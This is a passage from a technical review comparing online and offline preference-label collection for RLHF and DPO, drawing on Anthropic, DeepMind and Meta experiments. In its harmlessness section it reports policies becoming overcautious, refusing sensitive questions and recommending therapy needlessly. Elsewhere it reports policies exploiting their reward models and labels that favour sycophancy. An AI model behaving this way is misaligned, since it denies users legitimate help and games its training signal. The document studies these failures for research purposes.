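| Rejection sampling | The starting model's best answer out of, usually, 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | A succession of models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None | 67% |

For the second set, a reward model trained on the base data scored the 16 answers, and labelers saw the one with the highest score. For the third, the team deployed newly trained models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, it mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. It also kept several models in use at once, partly because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied and a single model might have given labelers answers that were too similar.

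Bai and colleagues found that reward models were less reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a shortage of good answers in the data. A reward model can learn to tell a good answer from a very good one only from pairs in which both answers are good, and such pairs can be very rare. Both answers score in the top 1% of what the starting model writes for a prompt in one out of 10,000 ordinary pairs, or about four pairs in the base set. The best of 16 answers falls in the top 1% about 15% of the time. If every answer in the second set were the best of 16, about 1,150 of its 52,000 pairs would compare two top-1% answers.

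The accuracy figures are for a reward model trained on all three sets and tested on held-out comparisons from each. Accuracy could decline even if the later labels were just as good, because answers become more alike as they improve, which makes people's choices between them harder to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even a perfect reward model is right only 74% of the time when two answers are about 1.05 points apart, and 67% of the time when they are 0.7 apart. It would be more useful to test the online set on a reward model that had never trained on it, since that would show how much an older reward model misses.

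In the first of Anthropic's two comparisons, crowdworkers clearly preferred a policy trained with all three sets of data to one trained with only the first two, which the company called its static dataset. But the preferred policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For example, its reward model could process twice as much of a conversation.

The second comparison removed those differences. One policy's reward model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other's trained on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each set. The team used only helpfulness data and identical settings. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Replacing two thirds of the original labels with later ones had improved the assistant without requiring more labels, and this is the strongest human-labeled evidence for online collection.

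### What else differed between the runs

A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, so the size-matched test does not isolate what the weekly RLHF models contributed. Rejection sampling was already a round of online collection by the definition used here, because people were judging answers that an earlier reward model had improved. The test therefore supports returning to labelers after the first round, but it does not show that five weekly updates are better than one good round of rejection sampling. Anthropic did not report a size-matched test of that. The first comparison comes closer, but it is confounded by extra data and better settings.

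Anthropic also let its pool of crowdworkers change over time, and Bai and colleagues think the workers' quality probably improved. When the team began selecting workers, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so a few arrivals or departures could matter. Later labels may have been better simply because better labelers supplied them. The effect could also run the other way, since the team discouraged experienced workers from repeating themselves, and they may have drifted into more unusual conversations.

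The policies also differed in their training prompts. Each was trained on prompts from its own comparison data, along with others written by a model. Prompts in this kind of data include the conversation so far, so the policy for the mixture was trained to continue conversations with better assistants, like those it would have when crowdworkers tested it. Anthropic's diagnosis suggests that this matters. Reward models greatly overestimated how much people would like the online policies, and Anthropic attributed a significant part of the error to differences between the training prompts and the crowdworkers' real conversations.

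A cleaner experiment would have the same people label answers from the old and new models during the same weeks, using the same prompts for both and without knowing which model wrote each answer. It would still need judges who had not supplied the training labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Later research found that the labels in the data Anthropic released also favor sycophantic answers.

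Anthropic's training may also have been unusually dependent on fresh labels. Its KL coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced a policy's reward by less than a tenth of a point. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Because it barely constrained the policy, the reward model had to accurately score answers very different from those it was trained on.

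Anthropic's team split the static dataset in half and trained a reward model on each part. A policy trained against the first reward model earned similar scores from both until about 150,000 training samples, after which the second gave lower scores. This difference probably understates how much the first model overrated the policy, because both halves of the data had the same gaps and the two reward models could make the same mistakes. A team that uses a stronger penalty or stops training earlier might gain less from online collection than Anthropic did.

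### Harmlessness and exaggerated caution

The harmlessness data had no online part, and early in the project, many of Anthropic's policies became much too cautious. They gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. This looks like the failure that theory predicts for static data. The policies' helpfulness scores were still within the normal range, but their harmlessness scores had risen to the extreme upper end of the dataset, where the reward model had few examples to learn from.

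However, much of the problem comes from how the labels were collected. In these conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that one. Training then treated the other reply as preferred. Anthropic chose this procedure to explore how badly its models could behave, and it worked well for that. But each choice made the conversation more harmful, so after the first turn the data contained almost no examples of an assistant handling a harmful request well. Without those examples, the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply looks like.

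A policy can also score well on harmful requests simply by recognizing and declining them, whereas being helpful requires a different skill for every task. Training therefore reached the top of the harmlessness scale when the policy could still become much more helpful.

If Anthropic had collected online harmlessness data with the same instructions, crowdworkers might have seen a curt refusal next to a reply that explained the danger and tried to change the user's mind. Asked which was more harmful, they would have had no reason to choose the refusal, and some might have chosen the longer reply because it discussed the subject. These labels could have left the model's excessive caution in place or made it worse. Bai and colleagues considered collecting more data at the upper end of the harmlessness range, but noted that a plain refusal is hard to improve on if the only goal is to avoid harm.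 They planned instead to have crowdworkers choose the best reply.

In the meantime, they reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which required no new labels. The episode shows that a policy can overoptimize a poorly covered part of its data. How much of the caution came from static collection is unclear, because the two kinds of data also differed in the question crowdworkers answered, the direction conversations moved and how hard it was to earn a high score.

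### Human-labeled evidence since 2022

No comparable experiment with human labels is known from 2025 or 2026. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) still cites Anthropic's 2022 work and reports on Meta's Llama models as validation of repeated human labeling. Cost is one reason for the lack of newer experiments. Lambert writes that good human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

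Academic researchers usually use a model instead of people to label the data. For example, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses a reward model called PairRM to label both its on-policy and its off-policy answers. This ensures that both sets reflect the same preferences, which human labelers could not guarantee, but it leaves out human error and changes in the labelers. Researchers can also use Anthropic's released data, which keeps the base, rejection-sampling and online helpfulness comparisons in separate subsets, as *Leftover Lunch* (2023) describes. They can train on each subset, but they cannot remove the effects of changes in crowdworkers and prompts.

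The closest recent evidence comes from Meta and concerns reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with human annotators choosing the more engaging of two replies. The team collected batches of comparisons between September and December 2024, and after each batch it retrained its reward model on all the data collected so far. It then tested every version of the model on every batch, including those collected after that version was trained. Anthropic's results lack figures of this kind.

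When annotators judged replies in finished conversations, the September reward model correctly predicted 72.5% of the comparisons in its own batch and between 56% and 58% in the next three. When annotators chatted with the character themselves, accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%, no better than guessing. Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. On the December batch, adding the December labels raised accuracy from the November model's 62% to 74% for finished conversations, and from 55% to 67% for live ones. Keeping the old labels did not reduce accuracy, since the December model was also slightly more accurate than the September model on the September batch.

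Nie and colleagues also show that noisy labels can hide what a reward model has learned. In a separate test, training on new comparisons raised accuracy by about one point when the test used a single annotator's choice for each pair, but by about four points when it used only pairs on which three annotators agreed. But noise cannot explain the September model's poor results on later batches, because a retrained model did much better on the same comparisons.

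The decline is large for three months, but other things changed besides the policy. Users brought new topics and characters, Meta added image generation, and the questions put to annotators changed with the product. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes in the conversations that would have occurred even if the model had stayed the same. The drop in the reward model's accuracy also does not measure how much worse the resulting assistant would be. Nie and colleagues did not report training a chatbot on the September labels alone and asking people to compare it with one trained on the later batches.

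## Experiments that hold the labels fixed and vary the sampled answers

Whenever OpenAI and Anthropic went back to labelers, they collected new labels on new answers, so both changed at once. Researchers can separate the two effects by using the same preference dataset in both arms of an experiment. The offline arm trains the policy directly on the dataset's pairs. The online arm fits a reward model to those pairs (or a preference model, which compares two answers and selects one) and freezes it. The policy then generates new answers, which the frozen model evaluates. Both arms use the same human labels, so any gap between them must come from how they use those labels.

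The design can show whether a team with a fixed set of labels should keep generating answers, and how often. It can't show whether collecting labels online helps, or by how much, because no arm has people judge the new answers. We also can't infer this from the size of the gap between arms. If online sampling works well, it may have left little for new labels to add, or it may have moved the policy to answers that the frozen model judges badly, where new labels would add a lot.

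### Equal labels and equal drift

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" judge on human comparisons and used it to relabel four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chat Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers side by side. From then on, they used the golden judge in place of human raters. In the offline arm, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabeled pairs. In the online arm, they trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs and used it at every step to choose between two answers from the current policy.

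Both arms used the same loss, called IPO:

loss = (β log[π(chosen | x) / ρ(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / ρ(rejected | x)] − ½)²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap. At β = 0.1, training reaches that gap when it has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 148.

A final win rate can be low because a policy trained too little or too much, so Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model at many points during training. In both arms the win rate rose and then fell, the usual pattern of overoptimization. But at the same divergence the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena. Poor tuning of the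 offline arm is unlikely to explain the lead, because the team varied that arm's learning rate, β and training length while leaving the online settings fixed.

The golden judge also graded the finished policies, on prompts from the training data. The win rates therefore measure how well each policy learned this judge's preferences on those prompts. Another network's preferences may also be easier for a preference model to imitate than a crowd's.

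### What coverage and quality explain

An online run samples answers from the policy at every stage of training, so its answers cover a wider range than the original dataset. To test whether this coverage explains the advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, along with the preference model's choices, and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the same starting model receives the same updates. When the pairs are shuffled, the policy trains on the same answers and choices, but most come from an earlier or later stage of training than the one it has reached.

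Shuffled data closed little of the gap, except on Chat Arena, where the offline policy came much closer to the online one. Coverage theory gives no reason for the order to matter, because it assumes that training finds the best fit to the data, but Tang and colleagues' training evidently did not. However, light shuffling barely hurt performance, which dropped only when the order was well mixed, so a policy can apparently learn from slightly old answers.

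Another possible explanation is that the answers in the original datasets were too poor. To test this, the team took answers from the online policy after 4,000 training steps, when it performed very well, and had the golden judge label them. They then trained an offline policy on these pairs from the starting model, but it improved only slightly. In theory, the best policy under the IPO loss should improve on the policy that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that this prediction failed because it assumes the generating policy gives some probability to every possible answer, whereas a heavily trained policy produces a much narrower range.

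Closeness to the starting model did help. Pairing an answer from the starting model with one from the online policy after 800 steps worked much better than pairing answers from steps 800 and 4,000, even though both kinds of pair contrast a weaker answer with a stronger one. The original datasets were also hard to beat, and they were close to the starting model too, because the team had fine-tuned it on the answers in those datasets. An offline policy seems to need comparisons relevant to what it writes at the start of training.

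Comparisons from later rounds of online collection, which involve an advanced model's answers, may therefore be a poor dataset for training a fresh policy directly, even when every label is correct. Anthropic used its weekly batches to train reward models rather than to train the policy directly.

### Judging well and writing badly

Like DPO, IPO trains a policy that can also be used to predict which of two answers is preferred. On the relabeled datasets, Tang and colleagues' offline policies identified the preferred answer 60% to 70% of the time. The online policies scored slightly under 50%, which is below chance, but wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, the more accurate ones did not write noticeably better answers.

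An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy writes one kind of answer 98% of the time and kinds A and B 1% of the time each, and the dataset labels A as better than B. The policy can reach IPO's target by cutting B from 1% to 0.007%. It now ranks the pair correctly, but a user would hardly notice the change. If the policy had instead written A and B half the time each, the same change in the odds would make it write A 99% of the time. Online sampling mostly produces pairs like the second, because the policy wrote both answers.

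Training the offline policies in the experiment similarly lowered the probability of the chosen answers and lowered the probability of the rejected answers even more. The chosen answers also became less likely in the online runs, but their probability fell most steeply offline.

The separate preference model was a better judge than any of the policies, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data. It lost accuracy over the online run as the policy's answers moved away from those in the dataset, which helps explain why the online win rate eventually fell.

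Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only raises the probability of the better of two answers. The online advantage remained on two of the three datasets, with Chat Arena again the exception. But this time the shuffled data did about as well as the online run, so coverage could explain the advantage. Order may matter partly because of a weakness in losses like IPO and DPO, which work on the difference between two answers.

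The gap remained with larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, though, the shuffled data came closer to the online result as the policy grew, and so did ordinary offline training, more slowly. Current assistants are far larger, and the trend might continue or level off at their size. The finding that order matters more than coverage is therefore least certain for the models developers would want to apply it to.

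### The separate judge and the new answers

The online arm in these experiments has two advantages: its policy trains on new answers, and a separate network does the judging. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reports an experiment that partly separates them. The researchers fitted a preference model to static pairs from Anthropic's data, which a larger reward model had relabeled. They then used the preference model to estimate the probability that the chosen answer in each of those pairs was really better. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on these probabilities and the original labels, without generating new answers.

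This policy's average win rate was 68%, compared with 63% for ordinary DPO and 73% for iterative DPO after three rounds of new answers. In this experiment, a separate judge alone was enough to produce about half of iterative DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO's win rate was 41% after one round and 62% after two, so it overtook ordinary DPO only in the third round. Each round used a different third of the prompts.

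A further test suggests why the separate preference model helps. When the researchers flipped labels at random, a model trained with DPO could memorize the meaningless labels, but a preference model built on the same network could not. This fits the view of Swamy and colleagues that judging answers is simpler to learn than writing them.

In Swamy and colleagues' test with static answers from a single model, sampling more answers from that model did only about as well as ordinary DPO, because the new answers were of the same kind as the old ones. Results improved when they sampled answers from the policy after DPO had changed it.

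Training on new answers ranked by a frozen judge can also make the policy worse. In the preference distillation experiments, when 45% of the labels were flipped, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 38%, while iterative DPO had 19% after its first round and 11% after its third. In each round, the policy trained on the pairs that the faulty judge ranked furthest apart, then generated the next answers. When 30% of the labels were flipped, the judge was still accurate enough for iterative DPO to do better, with a win rate of 54% compared with 49% for ordinary DPO.

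### An earlier comparison that changed the judge

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, published earlier in 2024 by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, contributed to interest in online sampling for DPO. At each training step, a small Google model generated two answers and a much larger one, PaLM 2-L, labeled which was better. Human raters preferred the resulting model to ordinary DPO by 64% to 8% on Reddit summaries, with the rest ties. The figures were 59% to 20% for helpfulness and 60% to 4% for harmlessness.

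These margins are much larger than those in most later work, but the two arms learned from different labels. Ordinary DPO used human choices that others had collected earlier, while the online arm used labels from PaLM 2-L. The online arm lost to the offline one when a weaker model supplied its labels. With Gemini Pro as evaluator, the online policy won 82% of comparisons with labels from PaLM 2-L, 47% with labels from a medium-sized model, and 36% with labels from a model the same size as the policy.

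A side result from Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing fresh labels. They also ran online DPO with a frozen reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's judgments, and this policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one whose answers PaLM 2-L labeled at every step. Both policies relied on preferences from the same source, so the result suggests that freezing those preferences in a reward model makes the policy worse. However, the reward model may have been less accurate than PaLM 2-L even on answers like those it was trained on, and the policy trained with PaLM 2-L's direct labels also received far more judgments. The team estimated that a visible change in behavior took about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, which is more than most projects could ask people to label. Experiments that use simulated labelers and count every label are a better guide to how much a limited number of fresh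 labels would add.

### Semi-online training

A team can train partway between offline and fully online by periodically refreshing the model that writes the answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, from Meta, calls this semi-online training and compares several refresh intervals, with each run starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the offline arm, the starting model wrote all the answers in advance. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely.

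| | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

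On math problems, refreshing every 100 steps was as good as refreshing at every step, and both beat offline training by about five points. For chat, a 100-step interval made training too unstable to use. Refreshing every ten steps nearly matched fully online training on AlpacaEval but fell seven points short on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every five steps nearly matched it on Arena-Hard but fell short on AlpacaEval, by less than seven points. Some of this is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for the two tests to favor different intervals.

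The math half of the experiment does not really hold the labels fixed, because a program checked each final answer against the known solution. The online arm therefore received new, almost always correct judgments of its new answers. The chat half is closer to the usual case, because an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, judged the answers in every arm. Offline training still scored 30 points lower than online training on AlpacaEval, even though its pairs came from the starting model and pairs like these helped most in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

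Part of that gap may be due to repetition. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and 1,500 training steps amount to about 47 passes through them. The online policy generated new answers on each pass, while the offline policy trained on the same pairs each time, although the team chose the best checkpoint to guard against overtraining. With more prompts, the offline policy might have done better. Fully online chat training also lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, a decline that the win rates did not capture.

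In *Humanline* (2025), online DPO also refreshes the sampled answers in rounds, because generating them at every step was slower, cost more and gave worse results.

The best schedule also depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own answers with a static dataset of answers from other models, using the same automatic judge to label both. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from a first round of training on its own answers, compared with 3.1 from the static data. Zephyr, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the static data. After that static round, a second round added 12.5 points if it used Zephyr's own answers and 3.0 if it used static data again. Phi-2, a small model, got slightly worse when it began with its own answers.

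Zephyr probably wrote too few good answers at first to learn from them. Online sampling can only choose among answers that the policy already writes, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out, so it cannot teach a model good behavior that the model almost never shows.

### How old the answers can be

Large training systems often deliberately use answers from earlier versions of the policy, so that the machines generating text don't have to wait for the machines updating the policy. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system, reports that accepting older answers cut the time per step from 75 to 45 seconds with a similar gain in reward per step. But older answers slowed learning in a small test with a 3-billion-parameter model and ten samples.

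Many reinforcement learning methods correct for the age of answers by weighting each one by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that these weights become very uneven as answers age, so a few answers dominate each update. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, that one has half the total weight, and the batch is equivalent to only about four equally weighted answers. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when this happens and adjust the baseline against which they compare rewards. With these changes, training on math and general reasoning stayed stable with answers up to 128 steps old.

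How much the age of the answers matters therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a refresh every 8 to 128 updates. Accuracy under the paper's own method stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%, while GRPO reached 39.0% at the longest interval, or 40.7% with a common correction. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), going from 4 to 16 updates per batch of answers lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model under all three algorithms tested, with or without the paper's proposed fix. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), by contrast, reports that a method designed for old answers matched or beat GRPO on competition math and programming. DPO does not use these weights, which may be one reason it worked with infrequent refreshes in Meta's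 math runs.

Even the longest of these intervals is 128 updates, whereas a weekly round of human labeling can span a whole training run. Most of the tests also use problems with checkable solutions, where grading is as reliable on the newest answers as on the oldest. A reward model fitted to human choices may be less reliable on newer answers, and Meta's chatbot team saw one lose most of its accuracy within three months. A team can therefore refresh its answers every hundred steps without trouble and still be training with a reward model that is badly out of date.

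## Experiments with simulated labelers over many rounds

A team that replaces human labelers with a model, called a simulator, can collect new judgments on new answers hundreds of times in a single run, then repeat the run with a different method. The simulator is usually a reward model much larger than the models being trained, and each of its choices counts as one label. These experiments can therefore measure how many static labels are needed to match one fresh label, which experiments with a frozen reward model cannot. The results apply to human labelers only to the extent that people judge answers as the simulator does.

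### Four ways to collect the same labels

The largest experiment of this kind is Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices from a judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The judge scores two answers, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of preferring each answer, and picks one at random according to that probability, so its labels are noisy. The team used 200,000 prompts for training, with one comparison per prompt and 64 prompts per batch. They used another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 more for the final evaluation. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

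In the offline version, the judge labels a static dataset of answer pairs written by the starting model. The policy then samples new answers as it trains, and a frozen reward model scores them. Because this version also uses new answers, they alone cannot explain any advantage the other versions show.

The periodic version collects choices in batches of 25,600 per round. After each round, the team pools all the choices so far and retrains both models from their starting points, as Anthropic did. A budget of 200,000 choices allows about eight rounds.

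The online version never restarts training. For each of 64 prompts, the current policy writes 16 answers and the judge compares two picked at random. The online version then uses the 64 choices to adjust the reward model slightly, uses the reward model to adjust the policy slightly, and moves on to the next 64 prompts. The fourth version, information-directed exploration, does the same but selects which two answers to compare.

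In all four versions, the policy trains on pairs of answers. The signal for each answer is the reward model's probability that it beats the other one, minus a half. If the reward model gives one answer a 73% chance of winning, that answer gets +0.23 and the other gets −0.23. The online versions use the labeled pair and a pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, according to the reward model. They also use pairs from a second batch of 64 prompts, which the judge does not label. A penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its own recent parameters. Because that average follows the policy, the penalty slows the policy's drift but does not limit its total drift over time.

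Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much less well than their online version. This is what we would expect if, as Swamy and colleagues argue, judging is easier to learn than writing.

### A collapse late in training

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then rapidly got worse. A team can return to a copy of the policy saved before the collapse, or delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate, but in DeepMind's tests both remedies gave a weaker final model. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With it, the collapse disappeared without lowering the learning rate. A nudge of 0.02 (a value chosen here for illustration) would change the signals in the example to +0.25 and −0.21.

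The reason this works is not obvious. If the policy trained on all its possible answers in proportion to their probability, the nudge, a constant added to every signal, would cancel out, but in practice the policy trains on a handful of answers per prompt. Lowering the probability of one of them moves that probability to other text, as can happen with DPO, and that text may be worse than anything the policy has written so far. The nudge makes the increases slightly larger than the decreases, which may keep the probability on answers the policy already writes.

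If the labelers were people, a collapse would also waste the labels collected during it. Asghari and colleagues developed all four versions by trial and error, and their label counts exclude the failed runs. With a simulator, those runs used only computing time, but a team using human labelers would have had to pay for the labels.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The fourth version chooses pairs using an estimate of its reward model's uncertainty. The team added 100 scoring networks to the reward model, increasing its parameter count by less than 5% in total. Each one sums the outputs of a fixed random network and a network trained on the labels. The random networks make the 100 scores differ at first. Training reduces these differences on answers similar to those already labeled, but they remain on other answers.

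The 16 answers to each prompt form 120 possible pairs. Each network predicts the probability that the judge prefers the first answer of a pair, and the algorithm sends the judge the pair on which these predictions vary most. This differs from choosing the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, and a label would only record an outcome that the reward model already predicts to be random. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label will show which half is closer to the truth.

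One of the paper's examples is a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

### What the tenfold gain includes

With information-directed exploration, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. The periodic and online versions also did better than offline training. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had already found that choosing queries by uncertainty greatly reduced the number needed, but only the reward model learned from them. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in other earlier work at two to five times.

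The tenfold figure combines the effects of several changes. The winning version used fresh labels, chose its pairs, added the nudge, and trained on the best and worst of 16 answers, while the offline policy trained on random pairs without a nudge. The winning version also generated 32 answers per label, compared with about four for the offline policy, so it had many more chances to use its reward model. The experiment lacks an offline run with the nudge and the best-and-worst pairs, which would show how much of the gain comes from the labels.

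The periodic version is a cleaner test of fresh labels because it trains each policy as the offline version does and changes only which answers the judge sees. Its advantage over offline training is therefore evidence in itself for batched collection. But it is identical to offline training until its first round ends at 25,600 choices, so it adds no evidence for the result at 20,000.

The same simulator supplied the preference labels and judged which method won, so, as in OpenAI's summarization experiment, a method could win partly by fitting the simulator's particular preferences.

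### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that with a million labels their algorithm would match offline training on a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b controls how fast the remaining shortfall from 100% shrinks. Doubling the labels multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−b). To find how many offline labels match a given number of online ones, set the two curves equal and solve for the offline count:

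n_off = a_off (n_on/a_on)^(b_on/b_off)

Dividing by n_on gives the gain, which grows in proportion to n_on raised to the power (b_on/b_off − 1). The paper puts the gain at about 10 for 20,000 labels and about 1,000 for a million. The gain thus rises 100-fold while the labels rise 50-fold, so

50^(b_on/b_off − 1) = 100, and b_on/b_off = 1 + ln 100/ln 50 ≈ 2.2

With this ratio, each time the number of online labels doubles, matching the result offline takes about 4.5 times as many labels. If the ratio were 1, the gain would stay at 10 however many labels the team collected. A ratio of 1.5 would give a gain of about 70 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2 would give 500. The thousandfold claim therefore depends on how steep the two curves are relative to each other, which was measured with far fewer labels than the claim covers. With one choice per prompt, no run could have used more than 200,000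 labels, but the projection extends the online curve to five times that number and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

When the offline curve is shallow, small errors in the measured win rate also cause large errors in the offline label count. If b_off is 0.1, raising the offline win rate from 80% to 81% would take 67% more labels, and raising it from 80% to 85% would take about 18 times as many. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, chance alone can move a measured win rate by about a point.

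The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate than online training, beyond some point no number of static labels would match the online policy, and the gain would have no finite value. If both level off at the same win rate, extra labels would eventually make little difference to either. The thousandfold gain is extrapolated from the tenfold gain measured in a simulator, and nobody has tested it with a million labels from people or from a model.

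### Whether choosing pairs helps

Results from other experiments differ on how much a team gains by choosing which pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a selection method in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then selects the pairs whose two answers differ most in DPO's implicit score. Across judges ranging from a small DeBERTa model to GPT-5, it gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of labeling and updating took about 20 times as long. A team that pays people to label might accept the extra computing time if the method reduced the number of labels needed, but it did not do so in these experiments.

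The method did protect one weak model, Gemma-2B, from losing accuracy on standard benchmarks. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, mostly because a few runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the average change was less than half a point. The method protected the stronger models much less.

The two results can both be right because the selection methods differed. Oh and colleagues tested only one method, which relied on DPO's implicit score. Swamy and colleagues found that score to be less accurate than a separate reward model. DeepMind's method used a separate reward model and selected for disagreement instead of a wide gap.

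*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more rules, using answers from a different source. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models each wrote an answer, a rule chose two of the answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The team updated an uncertainty-aware reward model after every batch and used it to choose the next pairs. They then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows gains over the untrained model, in points out of 100, for five of these rules and one that needs no judge.

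| How the rule picks a pair | Average gain of the DPO model on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that may each be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that may be the best, one that may be the worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
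| Always a large Qwen model over a tiny one, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Pairs with a large predicted gap in quality were by far the best for DPO. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better model than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection. Much of the DPO gain came from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, and the gains in mathematics were smaller.

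The most uncertain pairs were worse than random ones for DPO. This seems to contradict DeepMind's result, but the two experiments used their labels differently. DeepMind trained a reward model on its labels, then trained the policy on answers that the reward model scored far apart. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on their labeled pairs, and a policy learns little from two answers of similar quality. When they trained reward models, uncertain pairs did slightly better than random ones, by a margin just below their threshold for significance. A team might therefore do best to have people label the uncertain pairs, then train the policy on pairs that the resulting reward model scores far apart, although neither group tested this division directly.

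Under the rule in the last row of the table, an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is always treated as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This rule produced the best DPO model without any judgments, which complicates any claim about saving labels. Much of what DPO learns from wide gaps between answers may not require a labeler. However, the same data produced the worst reward model in the table and performed much worse with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO.

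These answers came from a fixed pool of models, so the experiment is not online collection, even though each batch of labels influenced the next. The pool probably made selection more useful, because thirty models of very different sizes produce much wider gaps than repeated samples from a single policy. This may be why selecting wide gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues.

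### Overoptimization from round to round

DeepMind's results show how fast a policy improves, but provide less evidence on whether new labels stop it from exploiting its reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied that problem over four rounds. In each round, a policy answered 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of prompts for simulated experiments, and a 7-billion-parameter judge labeled a pair of answers to each instruction. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. These models are tiny by current standards, which let the team repeat nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

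After the first round, optimizing the policy further eventually made it much worse. Once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, its average score from the judge dropped below zero while the reward model's score stayed high. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because, with the team's coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward.

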